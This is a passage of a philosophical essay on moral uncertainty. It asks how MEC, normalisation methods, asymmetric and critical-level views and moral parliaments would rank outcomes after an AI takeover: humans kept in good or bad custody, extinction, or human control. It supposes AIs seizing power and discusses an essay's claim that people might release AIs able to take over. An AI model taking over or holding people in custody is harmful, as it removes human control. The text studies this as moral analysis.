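Suppose first that the only options are bad custody and extinction. On the person-affecting view, bad custody scores 1 and extinction scores 0. On the total view, the scores are reversed. If *c* is the credence in the total view, bad custody has an expected score of 1 − *c* and extinction has an expected score of *c*, so extinction ranks higher when *c* is above 50%. The 80 trillion slightly bad lives no longer count for more than the eight billion half-good ones. Greaves and Ord note that equalising ranges over just the two options under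 comparison rules out any difference in stakes. With only two theories, MEC then gives the same answers as My Favourite Theory.

Now add human control to the list. The range on the person-affecting view is 8 × 10⁹, from extinction to human control. On the total view it is 10¹⁶ + 8 × 10¹², from bad custody to human control. Dividing by these ranges gives new scores:

| Outcome | Person-affecting view | Total view |
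|---|---|---|
| Human control | 1 | 1 |
| Bad custody | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.0008 |

Bad custody has an expected score of 0.5 × (1 − *c*), and extinction has 0.0008 × *c*. These are equal when *c* = 0.5 / 0.5008, or about 99.8%. The threshold is so high because human control widens the range on the total view so much that a difference of eight trillion units is less than a thousandth of it, while a difference of four billion units is half the range on the person-affecting view.

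After a takeover, human control is no longer possible, but including it in the comparison could still change how extinction ranks against bad custody. Someone with 90% credence in the total view would rank extinction above bad custody when comparing only those two, and below it when the comparison also includes human control.

Options that really are available can have the same effect. Take a person with 80% credence in the total view, who picks extinction when the only alternative is bad custody. Then a harsher custody becomes possible, in which the descendants live at −1 instead of −0.1. On the total view this is 8 × 10¹³ worse than extinction, so extinction now scores 1, bad custody 0.9 and harsh custody 0. On the person-affecting view both kinds of custody score 1 and extinction scores 0. The expected scores are:

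- bad custody: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92
- extinction: 0.8
- harsh custody: 0.2

The person now picks bad custody only because someone has added an option that comes last. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that methods which normalise over the available options behave like this. They tentatively accept it because nobody could work out a normalisation over every conceivable option. Range normalisation would also fail over every conceivable option, because one can always add more happy or more miserable people, so the total view has no best or worst outcome. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects unanimous agreement must depend on irrelevant options, unless it lets a single theory decide everything.

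The choice between good custody and fighting has three possible outcomes: human control, good custody and extinction. Both views score human control 1 and extinction 0, so the expected score of fighting equals the chance of victory. Good custody scores 0.5 on the person-affecting view and 0.004 on the total view, so at 10% credence in the total view its expected score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.4504. A government should therefore fight only if its chance of victory is above about 45%, compared with 0.4% under content-based matching.

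**Variance normalisation.** Giving theories equal ranges doesn't always give them equal influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a woman who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved, and 1% in an absolutist theory that puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale. If the ranges are equal, the difference between lying and not lying on the absolutist theory is as large as the full utilitarian range, so she must not lie. The absolutist theory outweighs the utilitarian one because so many of its options sit at the extremes.

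They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. This means subtracting each theory's mean from its values and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They reason that a theory that ranks all options equally has no influence on any choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its values lie from the nearest set of equal values. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord likewise defend variance as most plausibly giving every theory "equal say".

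With only two options, equalising variance is the same as equalising ranges, and the threshold is again 50%. With human control, bad custody and extinction, each given equal weight, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In units of 8 × 10⁹, the values on the person-affecting view are 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.408.
2. In units of 10¹⁶, the values on the total view are 1, −0.0008 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.472.
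3. The difference between bad custody and extinction is 0.5 / 0.408 = 1.225 on the person-affecting view and 0.0008 / 0.472 = 0.0017 on the total view.
4. Extinction ranks higher when *c* is above 1.225 / (1.225 + 0.0017), or about 99.9%.

Variance also depends on how finely the options are divided. Listing extinction twice, once as a quick death and once as a slow one, changes both standard deviations. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord fix this by giving each option a weight and splitting that weight when the option is divided. Without this fix, listing extinction twice would move the threshold here only from 99.86% to 99.85%.

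| Method | Credence in the total view above which extinction outranks bad custody | Chance of victory needed to give up good custody, at 10% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based matching | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Equal ranges or variances, two options under comparison | 50% | 50% |
| Equal ranges, three outcomes | 99.8% | 45% |
| Equal variances, three outcomes | 99.9% | 46% |

Dependence on the option list is a serious flaw in structural methods, but a worse one is that they can't take account of what two theories have in common. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals. Someone who moved from the first to the second would naturally think that humans matter as much as before and that animals matter too. But in their example, with a hundred humans and eight hundred animals, equalising ranges makes each human worth only a fifth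 as much on the second theory as on the first.

The effect is far larger in the running example, where equal ranges over the three outcomes make *k* about 1 in 1,250,000. Someone who came to accept the total view would have to conclude that everyone now alive matters over a million times less than they had thought, just because future people matter too. If human control were worth 10²⁴ lives instead of 10¹⁶, people now alive would matter over a hundred trillion times less. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore recommend variance normalisation only for incomparable theories, and reject it as an account of how comparable theories compare.

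### A scale outside the theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain how stakes can be compared across theories by treating choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Two worlds could contain the same objects in the same mass proportions, but with everything in one twice as heavy. They think two moral theories can likewise agree on every ranking and every proportion while more is at stake on one of them. On this *universal scale* account, "the total view" is a family of infinitely many theories, each with its own *k*, and a person has some credence in each.

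This answers the sceptic's claim that comparisons between theories are meaningless, but it doesn't supply the comparisons. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would choose among versions of a theory the same way they choose among moral theories, using intuition and argument and changing existing beliefs no more than necessary. Greaves and Ord add that a "hysterical" version, on which everything matters a million times more, deserves very little credence.

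Spreading credence over several versions of a view raises the *two envelopes problem*, in which an average of uncertain ratios depends on which quantity one holds fixed. Suppose someone thinks that, if the total view is true, there is a 99% chance that *k* is 1 in 1,250,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1. The average *k* is about 0.01, so extinction outranks bad custody once credence in the total view is above about 5%. Suppose instead that they hold the total view's unit fixed and have the same doubts about the person-affecting view. There is then a 99% chance that a present life is worth 1,250,000 total-view units and a 1% chance that it is worth one. The average is about 1.24 million, which raises the threshold to 99.8%. On the universal scale account these are two different beliefs, so the thresholds don't contradict each other, but few people could say which belief they hold.

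Subjectivists about these comparisons think no single value of *k* is correct. Greaves and Ord compare this position to a common view of probability. On the subjectivist view, everyone must settle on some scale, but a wide range of scales is reasonable and no rule picks one out. Two people with the same credences and the same facts could then rank bad custody and extinction differently without either making a mistake.

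Even so, a person's choices must fit together. Riedener proves that if rankings under uncertainty satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respect agreement between theories, they amount to maximising expected value on some common scale. His result lets us work backwards from a judgement to a scale. Someone who thinks that extinction should outrank bad custody only above 10% credence in the total view is committed to a *k* of 0.0045. With that *k* and 10% credence, they should give up good custody for a 0.5% chance of human control, which they may find much harder to accept. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object to explaining comparisons between theories by a person's choices, since people normally judge a choice reasonable because they already have some idea of what is at stake. The method is still a useful test of consistency, whatever explains the comparisons.

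### Do the two views share enough?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree with Greaves and Ord about the match between the total view and presentism, and call it intuitively obvious. The match also avoids the problem with prioritarianism, because the total view and presentism assign the same values to changes that affect only existing people. Every pair of options involving only such changes therefore gives the same unit for comparing the theories.

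A presentist can still object that identical proportions don't show identical amounts, because the two views may value a present life for different reasons. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Sophie, who believes her family's welfare matters more than a stranger's because of her relationship with them. She then comes to think everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she has such a relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more. Both conclusions rank every option the same way, but more is at stake if the second is true.

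Presentists could be in Sophie's position. Some may think that people alive today matter because they, unlike merely possible people, can have claims on us. If such a presentist became convinced that well-being is valuable wherever it occurs and that claims add nothing, a present life would be worth less on the new view than on the old one, and *k* would be below 1. Others may instead come to think that future people have claims too, which would keep *k* at 1.

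The effect depends on the size of the discount. If claims accounted for half the value of a present life, *k* would be ½ and the threshold for ranking extinction above bad custody would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%. If they accounted for 99% of it, the threshold would be about 5%, and a government with 10% credence in the total view should still give up good custody for a 0.4% chance of victory. Content-based matching would therefore have to be wrong by a factor of thousands before bad custody outranked extinction for someone who gives the two views equal credence.

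A presentist who thinks that the two kinds of value have nothing in common could reject every such figure, and would then be a sceptic about comparing this pair. But anyone who accepts some fixed scale and finds a 0.4% chance of victory far too low must heavily discount the total view. To require even a 25% chance at 10% credence, they would have to value a life on the total view at about 1/137,000 of a life on the person-affecting view. On that scale, bad custody outranks extinction for anyone whose credence in the total view is below 98.6%, even though trillions of people would have lives worse than never existing.

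## Which other theories see astronomical stakes in custody?

Greaves and Ord claim only that the total view overpowers the rivals they examined. To resist, they explain, a theory would have to favour the risky option in their extinction-risk case by an amount that grew without limit as the threatened population grew. A theory that reversed the sign of every value on the total view would do this, but nobody holds it. They doubt that any serious theory would do so, with the partial exception of critical-level views.

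Their doubt rests on cases in which future people live well, but people in custody may not. Under several other theories, the stakes are also in the trillions or more, depending on how the captives live, how long they live and what their captors could do with the same resources.

### Views that count only bad lives

Many people think there is no moral reason to create a happy person but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry. Rozendal argues in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019) that asymmetric views can meet Greaves and Ord's condition, because the harm of bad lives adds up without limit.

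On the strictest asymmetric view, additional bad lives make an outcome worse, additional good lives add nothing, and the well-being of people who already exist counts as usual. If bad custody is certain, this view gives the same result as the total view, because the descendants subtract 8 × 10¹² on both. The 0.05% threshold for ranking extinction above bad custody therefore applies to a person's combined credence in the two views. If someone rejects the total view entirely because it implies a duty to create happy people, but gives even 0.1% credence to the strict asymmetric view, MEC still ranks extinction above bad custody.

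The two views have different implications when nobody knows whether custody will be good or bad. Suppose custody has a 10% chance of being bad and a 90% chance of being good.

- On the asymmetric view, the expected loss is 0.1 × 8 × 10¹² = 8 × 10¹¹.
- On the total view, the expected gain is 0.9 × 4 × 10¹³ − 0.1 × 8 × 10¹² = 3.52 × 10¹³.

The gain is 44 times the loss, so extinction ranks higher only if credence in the asymmetric view is more than 44 times credence in the total view. That ratio depends heavily on the chance that custody will be bad:

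| Chance that custody is bad | Expected gain on the total view | Expected loss on the asymmetric view | Ratio of credences above which extinction ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 494 |
| 10% | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹¹ | 44 |
| 25% | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² | 14 |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 |
| 75% | 4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 0.7 |

These ratios leave out the present generation, whose survival is worth 4 × 10⁹ on every view. At a 10% chance of bad custody, including it raises the credence needed in the asymmetric view by half a percentage point. Someone with 1% credence in the total view would then need about 44.5% in the asymmetric view to rank extinction higher. Anyone with more than about 2.2% in the total view ranks custody higher, even if all their remaining credence goes to the asymmetric view. But someone with no credence in the total view needs only 0.5%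 in the asymmetric view to rank extinction higher, because the good lives then carry no weight and the person-affecting view's four billion units are too few to matter.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, examines a version of the strict view called the Harm Minimization View, on which people ought to choose whatever does the least total harm. He imagines creating a person, Eve, who will have a wonderful life if a coin lands heads or tails and a slightly bad one if it lands on its edge. If the view is extended to uncertain cases by adding up expected harm, it forbids creating her. For the same reason, Thomas writes, it "typically favours extinction", since some future people will have bad lives whatever happens.

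This applies to free people as much as to captives. If one in a thousand of the 10¹⁶ people under human control lived at −0.1, then on the strict view the loss would be 10¹² and extinction would be better than human control. If more than 0.8% lived at that level, even bad custody would be better than human control, because fewer people would live under it. Rozendal thinks such results discredit the strict view for most people, although some philosophers accept them.

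Thomas's own theories keep the Asymmetry but let additional good lives cancel the harm of bad ones, without ever counting good lives as a positive reason. He describes four versions, which differ on how far good lives can justify costs to existing people and on whether it matters which particular people come to exist. In the 10% gamble, three favour custody, because the good lives cancel the harm of the bad ones and the present generation's survival is then the deciding reason. The fourth first subtracts the present generation's gain from the harm of the bad lives, which leaves a large net harm. The good lives then cancel that harm, so either choice is permissible. None of the four produces the expected loss of 8 × 10¹¹. If bad custody were certain, there would be no good lives to cancel the harm, and all four would favour extinction.

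### Views that give bad lives extra weight

Rozendal concentrates on moderate asymmetric views, on which good lives count for something but less than equally bad ones. His main example gives bad lives ten times the weight of good ones. He shows that this view and the total view disagree about whether a future is better than extinction when its good lives contain between one and ten times as much well-being as its bad lives contain suffering. Above that range both views favour the future, and below it both favour extinction.

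At a 10% chance of bad custody, the ratio of expected good to expected bad is 45 to 1, so even a moderate view that counts bad lives at full weight and good lives at a tenth favours survival. At a 50% chance the ratio is 5 to 1, and the total and moderate views disagree. The total view gives custody an expected value of 1.6 × 10¹³, while the moderate view gives it 2 × 10¹² − 4 × 10¹² = −2 × 10¹².

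Rozendal points out that "ten times as heavily" is ambiguous when we compare the moderate view with the total view. It could mean that a bad life counts the same on both views and a good life counts a tenth as much on the moderate one. It could also mean that a good life counts the same on both and a bad life counts ten times as much. Someone with equal credence in the two views gets these results:

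- If good lives count a tenth, the expected value of custody is ½ × 1.6 × 10¹³ − ½ × 2 × 10¹² = 7 × 10¹², so custody ranks above extinction.
- If bad lives count tenfold, the expected value is ½ × 1.6 × 10¹³ − ½ × 2 × 10¹³ = −2 × 10¹², so extinction ranks above custody.

Matching the theories on people who already exist would favour the first reading for anyone who thinks a bad future life matters exactly as much as an equal loss to someone alive now, and the second for anyone who thinks it matters ten times as much.

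Another choice is whether the extra weight applies to whole lives or to moments of suffering. Suppose a captive's life in the running example's good custody, at a level of 0.5, consists of 0.7 units of happiness and 0.2 of suffering. If happiness counts a tenth as much as suffering, the life is worth 0.07 − 0.2 = −0.13. Someone who holds this view would rank good custody far below extinction, even though every captive would be glad to be alive.

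### Critical-level views

On a *critical-level view*, an additional life improves the world only if its well-being is above some positive level α. The value of an outcome is

V(X) = (X̄ − α) × |X|.

On critical-level views, a life with welfare between zero and the critical level α is good for the person who lives it but makes the world slightly worse. The stakes on these views grow with population size, as they do on the total view, which is the special case where α is zero.

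Greaves and Ord show that MEC blends the total view and a critical-level view into a single critical-level view. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view with level α assigns the same expected values as someone with 50% credence in one critical-level view with level α/5. The two original views count the same people and differ only in how much they subtract for each one, so the blended view subtracts the credence-weighted average: (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × α) / 0.5 = α/5.

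Greaves and Ord think that this will rarely matter for extinction risk, because future people will probably live well above any plausible average level. They add that mediocre lives could reverse the verdict, and life in custody may well be mediocre. Take α = 1, so that the blended level is 0.2, and suppose that the descendants live at +0.1, which is slightly better than not living. The calculation for 8 × 10¹³ descendants is:

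1. On the total view, they add 8 × 10¹², which 40% credence reduces to 3.2 × 10¹².
2. On the critical-level view, each life counts as 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. They subtract 7.2 × 10¹³, which 10% credence reduces to 7.2 × 10¹².
3. The sum is −4 × 10¹², a thousand times what the present generation gains by surviving.

Extinction therefore ranks higher, although nobody in this custody has a life that is bad for them. A person four times as confident in the total view as in the critical-level view ranks extinction above custody, which is the reverse of the total view's ranking.

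For someone with these credences, survival ranks above extinction only if life in custody is clearly better than barely tolerable. Good custody meets this condition, because the descendants live at 0.5, well above the blended level of 0.2. If the critical-level view's share of the combined credence rose to one half, the blended level would be 0.5 and good custody would be almost tied with extinction.

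A critical level of 1 is very demanding, however. In the running example, it is the level of a good life under human control, so on this view 10¹⁶ such lives would add nothing. With α = 0.2, the blended level would be only 0.04, and descendants at +0.1 would count in favour of survival. High critical levels also produce strange rankings of captive populations. With α = 1, a century of eight billion people living at +0.1 subtracts 7.2 × 10⁹, while a century of four billion living at −0.1 subtracts 4.4 × 10⁹, so the view ranks the smaller population higher even though its members' lives are not worth living.

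### A total view that counts AI minds

The total view in the running example adds up only human well-being. Most people who hold the total view would count any being that can fare well or badly, which may include AIs. Resources that keep humans alive could then support AI lives instead.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in 2023 that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He argued that an AI with even a slight preference for human survival might therefore spare people. But even that tiny share of a vast future's resources can be worth more than everything humans would gain from living in custody.

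Suppose that after a takeover AIs would live 10²⁴ good lives, the number that Greaves and MacAskill use for future beings in general. If custody reduced that number by a billionth, 10¹⁵ lives would be lost, 25 times the 4 × 10¹³ that good custody adds. If it reduced the number by a trillionth, 10¹² lives would be lost, a fortieth of what it adds. The break-even reduction is about one part in 25 billion. On this version of the total view, leaving the Earth intact could rank below extinction, while keeping people as uploads, which takes far fewer resources, could rank above it.

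Delay makes the comparison worse for humans. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. At Bostrom's 2003 estimate of ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay, a month would lose about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ lives, or 650,000 times the value of good custody.

All of this assumes that the AIs have good lives. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have well-being, and an AI that seized power for some arbitrary goal might create no happy minds. If the chance that its civilisation contained 10²⁴ good lives were below 4%, the expected loss from devoting a billionth of resources to custody would be less than the value good custody adds. If the AIs suffered, taking resources from them would make the world better.

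*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in September 2026, accuses utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity for the sake of happy AIs. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommends the essay and attributes it to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The essay argues that AIs may be able to produce far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They would then be real-life "utility monsters", a term from a thought experiment about a being so good at turning resources into happiness that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

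The essay discusses a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to give such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. It compares the human share to a terrarium and takes the split as evidence of what utilitarians would choose if they could not have both. But 0.01% is at least 100,000 times what Christiano thinks keeping humans alive would take, so humans would fare far better under this proposal than in most versions of custody.

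*Suicidal Compassion* concedes that possibly none of the people it criticises would endorse extinction, but warns that they might accept a risk of it. If voters decided to keep AIs under human control, for example, utilitarians might be tempted to release AIs that share their values and could take over. The evidence is mostly indirect, and the essay gives no case of anyone trading human safety for AI well-being. It lists AI company staff with ties to effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism, and quotes writers who favour handing power to AIs. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior.

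Commenters on the forum post replied that even someone who wanted a universe of flourishing AIs would have to solve alignment first, because a misaligned AI would pursue its own goals rather than well-being. They added that a utilitarian can favour human control because they doubt that AIs would have good lives, and that effective altruists are known for worrying about extinction. Another commenter objected that the essay treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, when slave owners would also have found impartial conclusions unwelcome.

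The first reply is strongest against people who hope a misaligned AI will take over. It is weaker against the essay's main example, in which people deliberately release AIs that share their values. Even then, on the numbers above, a utilitarian has a reason to kill humans only if the AIs' lives are very likely to be good, or if their civilisation would be so large that a small chance of good lives is enough.

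### Very long lives

Presentism's stakes also grow if existing people could live much longer. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom gets his figure of 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about the 40 years people have left now.

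He adds that people could tolerate an even higher probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, plausibly as high as 100%, since misaligned AI is far from certain to kill everyone. In the running example, suppose a takeover is certain and has a 25% chance of killing everyone, and that survivors live 1,400 years at half the level of a good life. The average person can then expect 0.75 × 1,400 × 0.5 = 525 good years, compared with 40 if nobody builds superintelligence. On a strictly presentist view, it would be better to let the AI take over. If the captors shared no medicine, the average person could expect only 15 good years, and on the same view building superintelligence would be much worse than not building it.

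Long lives also raise the value of surviving into bad custody. They make the present generation's gain larger while the harm to descendants stays at 8 × 10¹²:

| Remaining life of existing people in custody | Credence in the total view above which extinction outranks bad custody |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.05% |
| 1,400 years | 1.75% |
| 8,000 years | 10% |
| 80,000 years | none |

If existing people lived for 80,000 years, their well-being would balance the descendants' suffering even on the total view. Such long lives are not absurd for people who live as uploads. Bostrom calls a lifespan of 1,400 years conservative and notes that uploading with regular backups could make lives vastly longer.

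Copying could have a similar effect. If every copy of a living person counted as that person, making 2,000 copies of everyone, each living 40 years at half the level of a good life, would give each person 80,000 more years at that level. A presentist might reply that a copy is a new person and so doesn't count. The stakes on the person-affecting view would then depend on whether a copy is the same person, a question about personal identity that has little to do with ethics.

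Extreme longevity also brings the total and person-affecting views closer together. If a fixed population of eight billion never died, no one new could be born, so the same people would count on both views.

Many people would value a life 35 times as long at less than 35 times as much. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this with a curve from health economics on which each extra year adds a little less than the one before. If we apply that curve directly to the figures here, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Someone who was certain of the person-affecting view and expected long life only under human control would then need a 4.3% chance of victory, instead of 1.4%, to give up good custody.

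Longer lives also make the captors' treatment of people matter more. If an AI kept everyone now alive for 1,400 years at a level of −0.1, the loss on the person-affecting view would be 2.8 × 10¹⁰, and extinction would rank higher on that view too.

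## How would a moral parliament vote?

Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a theory has more influence when more is at stake according to it. A *moral parliament* instead fixes each theory's influence in advance. It is an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and one acts on the result. A theory with 10% credence has ten delegates out of a hundred, whether eight billion or 10¹⁶ lives are at stake according to it.

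### From a metaphor to a voting rule

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) traces the idea to Bostrom in 2006. His 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* gives a short version, which he called a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. In his example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates could still get their way on a few issues that matter most to them by giving up influence on other issues. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

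Bostrom left open how the delegates would bargain. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, called the model "under-specified" and suggested ways to develop it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) replaced the debate with formal bargaining theory. Newberry and Ord kept the parliament and chose a voting method for it.

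The obvious method is plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. It gives all the power to any bloc with more than half the seats. As Heitzig and Simmons (2020) point out in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, even a 49% faction may be unable to influence any decision. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, with a twist that Bostrom had already described:

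1. Each delegate has one vote on each motion.
2. Before voting, delegates negotiate. They can trade votes, propose new options or agree to back a compromise.
3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. There is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that they don't. Delegates who believe in the lottery have reason to bargain even with small minorities, because they expect every vote to shift the odds. Deciding by vote count instead of by lottery avoids the risk of picking an option that hardly any delegate supports.

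Suppose, for example, that option A scores 10 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, that option B scores the reverse, and that a compromise scores 6 on both. Theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40. If everyone votes for their favourite, theory 1's delegates expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 from the lottery and theory 2's expect 4.6. Now suppose the delegates negotiate, and 40 from each side agree to switch to the compromise, which then beats A by 80 votes to 20. Both sides expect more from the lottery than before, with theory 1's delegates expecting 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and theory 2's expecting 5. MEC, applied directly to these scores, would have chosen A over the compromise by 6.4 to 6.

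The same deal does much less for a small minority. With 90 delegates against 10, ten from each side would switch to the compromise. This would improve the lottery for the minority, but the lottery never takes place, so A would win with 80 votes to the compromise's 20.

### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord compare the main rules using Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The pork pie would give her the most pleasure and the curry the least.

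My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie. *My Favourite Option*, which chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible, picks the linguine, which is permissible under two theories in which Kira has a combined credence of 50%. According to *Moral Uncertainty*, Ted Lockhart suggested this rule and then rejected it. Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably pick the curry, because under the theories that prohibit the other dishes, much more is at stake than Kira's enjoyment. They expect their parliament to pick it too, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

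They then describe each rule as a parliament with its own procedure:

- My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power.
- My Favourite Option is approval voting. Delegates vote for every option they consider permissible, without tactics or deals.
- MEC is range voting. Delegates give each option a score, again without tactics or deals, and the highest total wins. Each way of comparing stakes between theories becomes a rule about scoring, such as reporting honestly on a common scale, or always giving the worst option 0 and the best 1.

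My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option can rank bad custody and extinction differently when several theories agree. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the person-affecting view, 30% in the total view and 30% in the strict asymmetric view, which counts extra bad lives but not extra good ones. My Favourite Theory favours bad custody, while My Favourite Option favours extinction because theories with a combined credence of 60% rank it higher. Newberry and Ord's parliament also favours extinction, by 60 votes to 40.

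### Ninety delegates against ten

Suppose the parliament has 90 person-affecting delegates and 10 total-view delegates, and it must choose between bad custody and extinction. Custody wins by 90 votes to 10. The person-affecting delegates vote for it because it is worth 4 × 10⁹ to them, and the total-view delegates vote for extinction because it saves them a loss of 8 × 10¹².

The parliament next chooses between guaranteed good custody and a gamble with a 10% chance of human control and a 90% chance of extinction. On the person-affecting view, the gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 8 × 10⁹ = 8 × 10⁸, a fifth of the value of custody. On the total view, it is 10¹⁵, 25 times the value of custody. Custody again wins by 90 to 10. If the two views' shares of the delegates were reversed, extinction would win the first vote and the gamble would win the second.

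| Delegates and rule | Bad custody or extinction | Good custody or the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 90 person-affecting, 10 total: plurality | bad custody | good custody |
| 90 person-affecting, 10 total: MEC with content-based matching | extinction | gamble |
| 90 person-affecting, 10 total: real lottery | 10% chance of extinction | 9% chance of extinction, 1% chance of human control |
| 10 person-affecting, 90 total: plurality | extinction | gamble |
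| 10 person-affecting, 90 total: MEC with content-based matching | extinction | gamble |
| 10 person-affecting, 90 total: real lottery | 90% chance of extinction | 81% chance of extinction, 9% chance of human control |

The parliament and MEC give different answers only when most delegates hold the person-affecting view. In that case, the parliament's answer is the one that someone 90% sure of that view would probably expect.

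However, the vote doesn't depend on the stakes. If the captives' descendants lived at −1 instead of −0.1, it would still be 90 to 10. Newberry and Ord call their method "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, but the sensitivity comes from compromises and from trades between decisions. With two options and one vote, a delegate who switches sides helps one theory by hurting the other, so the delegates have nothing to negotiate. The parliament then works like My Favourite Theory, and MacAskill and Ord's objection that this rule is reckless applies to it too, since a 50 to 49 majority could disregard eighty trillion bad lives.

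Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found the same pattern in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, where they trained software agents to act for utilitarianism and for deontology, which judges acts by rules. Each agent had a budget of votes weighted by the credence in its theory. In a simulated trolley problem, a runaway trolley would hit several people unless the agents voted to divert it onto a track with one person. The agent whose theory had more credence won however many people were in danger, because both agents used their whole budgets on the one decision. When each agent had a single budget for two trolley problems in a row, the agents saved votes for the second if little was at stake in the first, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

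Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a case with a middle option that was neither theory's favourite but avoided the worst outcome for each. The voters essentially never chose it. They knew that a majority was enough to win, whereas Newberry and Ord withhold this from their delegates. A choice between custody and extinction is closer to the single trolley problem, because it could be made only once.

The pretended lottery also causes a problem when options resemble each other. Suppose that 40 delegates prefer extinction to any form of custody. Another 60 prefer custody, but half of them would slightly rather live on Earth and the other half would slightly rather live as uploads. Those 60 have no reason to unite behind one form of custody, because they believe that the lottery gives survival a 60% chance either way. Extinction then wins with 40 votes, against 30 for Earth and 30 for uploads. Voting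 first on survival and then on the form of custody would prevent this, but someone has to notice that the two custody options should be grouped.

### If the lottery were real

If the person really drew a ticket, the 90 to 10 parliament would have a 10% chance of choosing extinction over bad custody. Extinction would kill all eight billion people, so the expected toll is 800 million deaths. Compared with certain custody, the lottery is worth a tenth less on the person-affecting view and is a tenth less bad on the total view. Each theory has influence in proportion to its credence before the draw, but afterwards only one theory gets the outcome it prefers.

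*Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021), a mathematical study of group decisions, gives a reason not to decide by lottery. It compares vetoes with the random dictator, a lottery in which one voter, drawn at random, chooses the outcome. The random dictator makes sense for dividing time between activities, while vetoes suit lasting choices, such as an expensive infrastructure project or an appointment for life. If people draw lots every week, a 10% minority gets its way about five times a year. After extinction there are no more draws, so a theory that lost could never be compensated.

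Vetoes don't give a reassuring result here either. If the options are bad custody, extinction and the gamble, and each of the two theories has one veto, the person-affecting delegates strike out extinction and the total-view delegates strike out bad custody. That leaves the gamble, which has a 90% chance of killing everyone and which the person-affecting view values a fifth as much as custody.

With 90 total-view delegates, however, only a real lottery gives the people alive today any chance of living. Under plurality voting, the parliament would be certain to choose extinction over bad custody, while the lottery would give them a 10% chance.

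### Votes that go in a circle

Newberry and Ord raise a serious objection to their own method. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. Whichever option the person picks, the parliament would have voted for another over it.

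With only the person-affecting and total views, the same bloc has the majority in every vote, so no circle can arise. Adding a third bloc can't create one if every delegate ranks human control above extinction. They would all prefer the gamble to certain extinction, because the gamble offers some chance of human control and otherwise ends in extinction. A circle therefore requires delegates who think a long human future would be worse than none.

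Negative utilitarians can rank extinction above survival under AI custody, because they count suffering and give no weight to pleasure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a 2019 survey of effective altruists in the post introducing its *Moral Parliament Tool*. About two thirds of the respondents were utilitarians, and a quarter of those leaned towards negative utilitarianism.

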